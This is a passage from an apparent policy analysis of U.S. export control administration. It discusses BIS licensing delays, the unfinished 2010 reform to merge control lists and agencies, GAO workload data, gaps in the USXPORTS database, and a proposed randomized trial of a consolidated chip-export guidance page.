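In its earlier survey report, CSIS recommended holding BIS to the legal deadlines, hiring more licensing officers with technical knowledge, telling applicants where their applications stand, and reviving the advisory committees. Only the last two are about information. A company can plan around a six-month wait if it knows in advance, so automatic status updates could be useful even if licences arrived no sooner.

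### The attempt at a single list, agency and computer system

In 2010 the Obama administration set out to consolidate U.S. export controls under one control list, one licensing agency, one computer system and one centre to coordinate enforcement. At the time, the State Department controlled exports of military goods and the Commerce Department controlled exports of dual-use goods, each with its own list. Bartlett and Poling (2015) explain in *Defending the "Higher Walls"* that the administration planned to reconcile the two sets of rules before merging the institutions.

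Officials largely carried out the first part, moving many less sensitive items, mostly parts and components, from the State list to the Commerce list and setting up the enforcement centre. Congress never passed the law needed to merge the lists and the agencies. An exporter in 2026 still has to work out which department controls a product before doing anything else.

GAO's workload figures allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Requests that BIS reviewed about which agency controlled a product fell by 84% between 2013 and 2023, from 1,203 to 191, and requests for an official classification fell by 34%. Such declines would follow if clearer lists had let companies find more answers themselves. However, GAO doesn't say what caused the decline, and companies may have had less reason to ask once the big transfer of products was over. Requests for BIS to decide whether a particular transaction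 needed a licence rose by 54% over the same period, so exporters did not need less help overall.

The Defense Department runs USXPORTS, which was supposed to become the single licensing database for every agency but has only partly done so. BIS processes applications in its own system and uses USXPORTS to pass them to the other departments. It keeps some reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified site and sends other material by classified email. Energy Department officials told GAO that they did not always know that a report on a buyer existed. Reviewers have sometimes recommended denying an application just to start the formal dispute process, which let them see all the information.

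An exporter whose application is in order may still wait longer because a reviewer in another department can't find a file. Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendation to give reviewers better access. BIS had asked for $3.5 million to start modernising its systems in 2025.

### Whether gathering guidance saves effort

None of these records and surveys measures how long a firm took to answer a question before and after officials put the guidance in one place. The closest evidence comes from ordinary trade permits. In *The Border Labyrinth* (2016), Carballo, Graziano, Schaur and colleagues studied Costa Rica's electronic "single window", which let exporters deal with several agencies through one system. Because the government introduced it gradually, the researchers could compare exports that went through the system with exports that did not yet. They found that it led to more exporting firms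 and more frequent shipments.

The Costa Rican evidence supports the general idea that fewer separate procedures help trade, but it is weaker evidence about a page of chip guidance. Costa Rica changed how firms applied for permits, while a guidance page only changes how they find out whether to apply. Also, an agency issuing a routine health certificate for fruit doesn't have to judge whether the buyer is lying about its owners.

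BIS could test a guidance page directly, at little cost. It would recruit compliance staff from small and large firms and give them the same ten cases, such as a Malaysian buyer with a Chinese tenant or a server that an American cloud company is sending to Thailand. A randomly chosen half would use the existing website, and the rest would use a page that brought the relevant documents together. BIS and outside lawyers would agree on the right answers beforehand.

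The researchers would record how long each participant took, whether the answer was right, and whether the participant would still have called a lawyer. Accuracy matters as much as speed, because a page that helps people reach a wrong answer quickly would do harm. At least one case should have no settled answer, such as a joint venture split equally between Chinese and Emirati companies, to test whether participants notice that they need to ask BIS.

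The trial could be small. If the time per case has a standard deviation of 20 minutes across people, about 63 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-minute difference. BIS could repeat the trial a few months later, after changing a rule, because chip guidance goes out of date quickly. A page that saved time in January could mislead people by June if nobody had updated it.

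BIS could also learn from records it already keeps. It could gather the guidance on chips six months before the guidance on encryption, and compare how many questions and incomplete applications it received on each subject during those months. To do this, it would need to start sorting its 35,516 calls and emails by topic.
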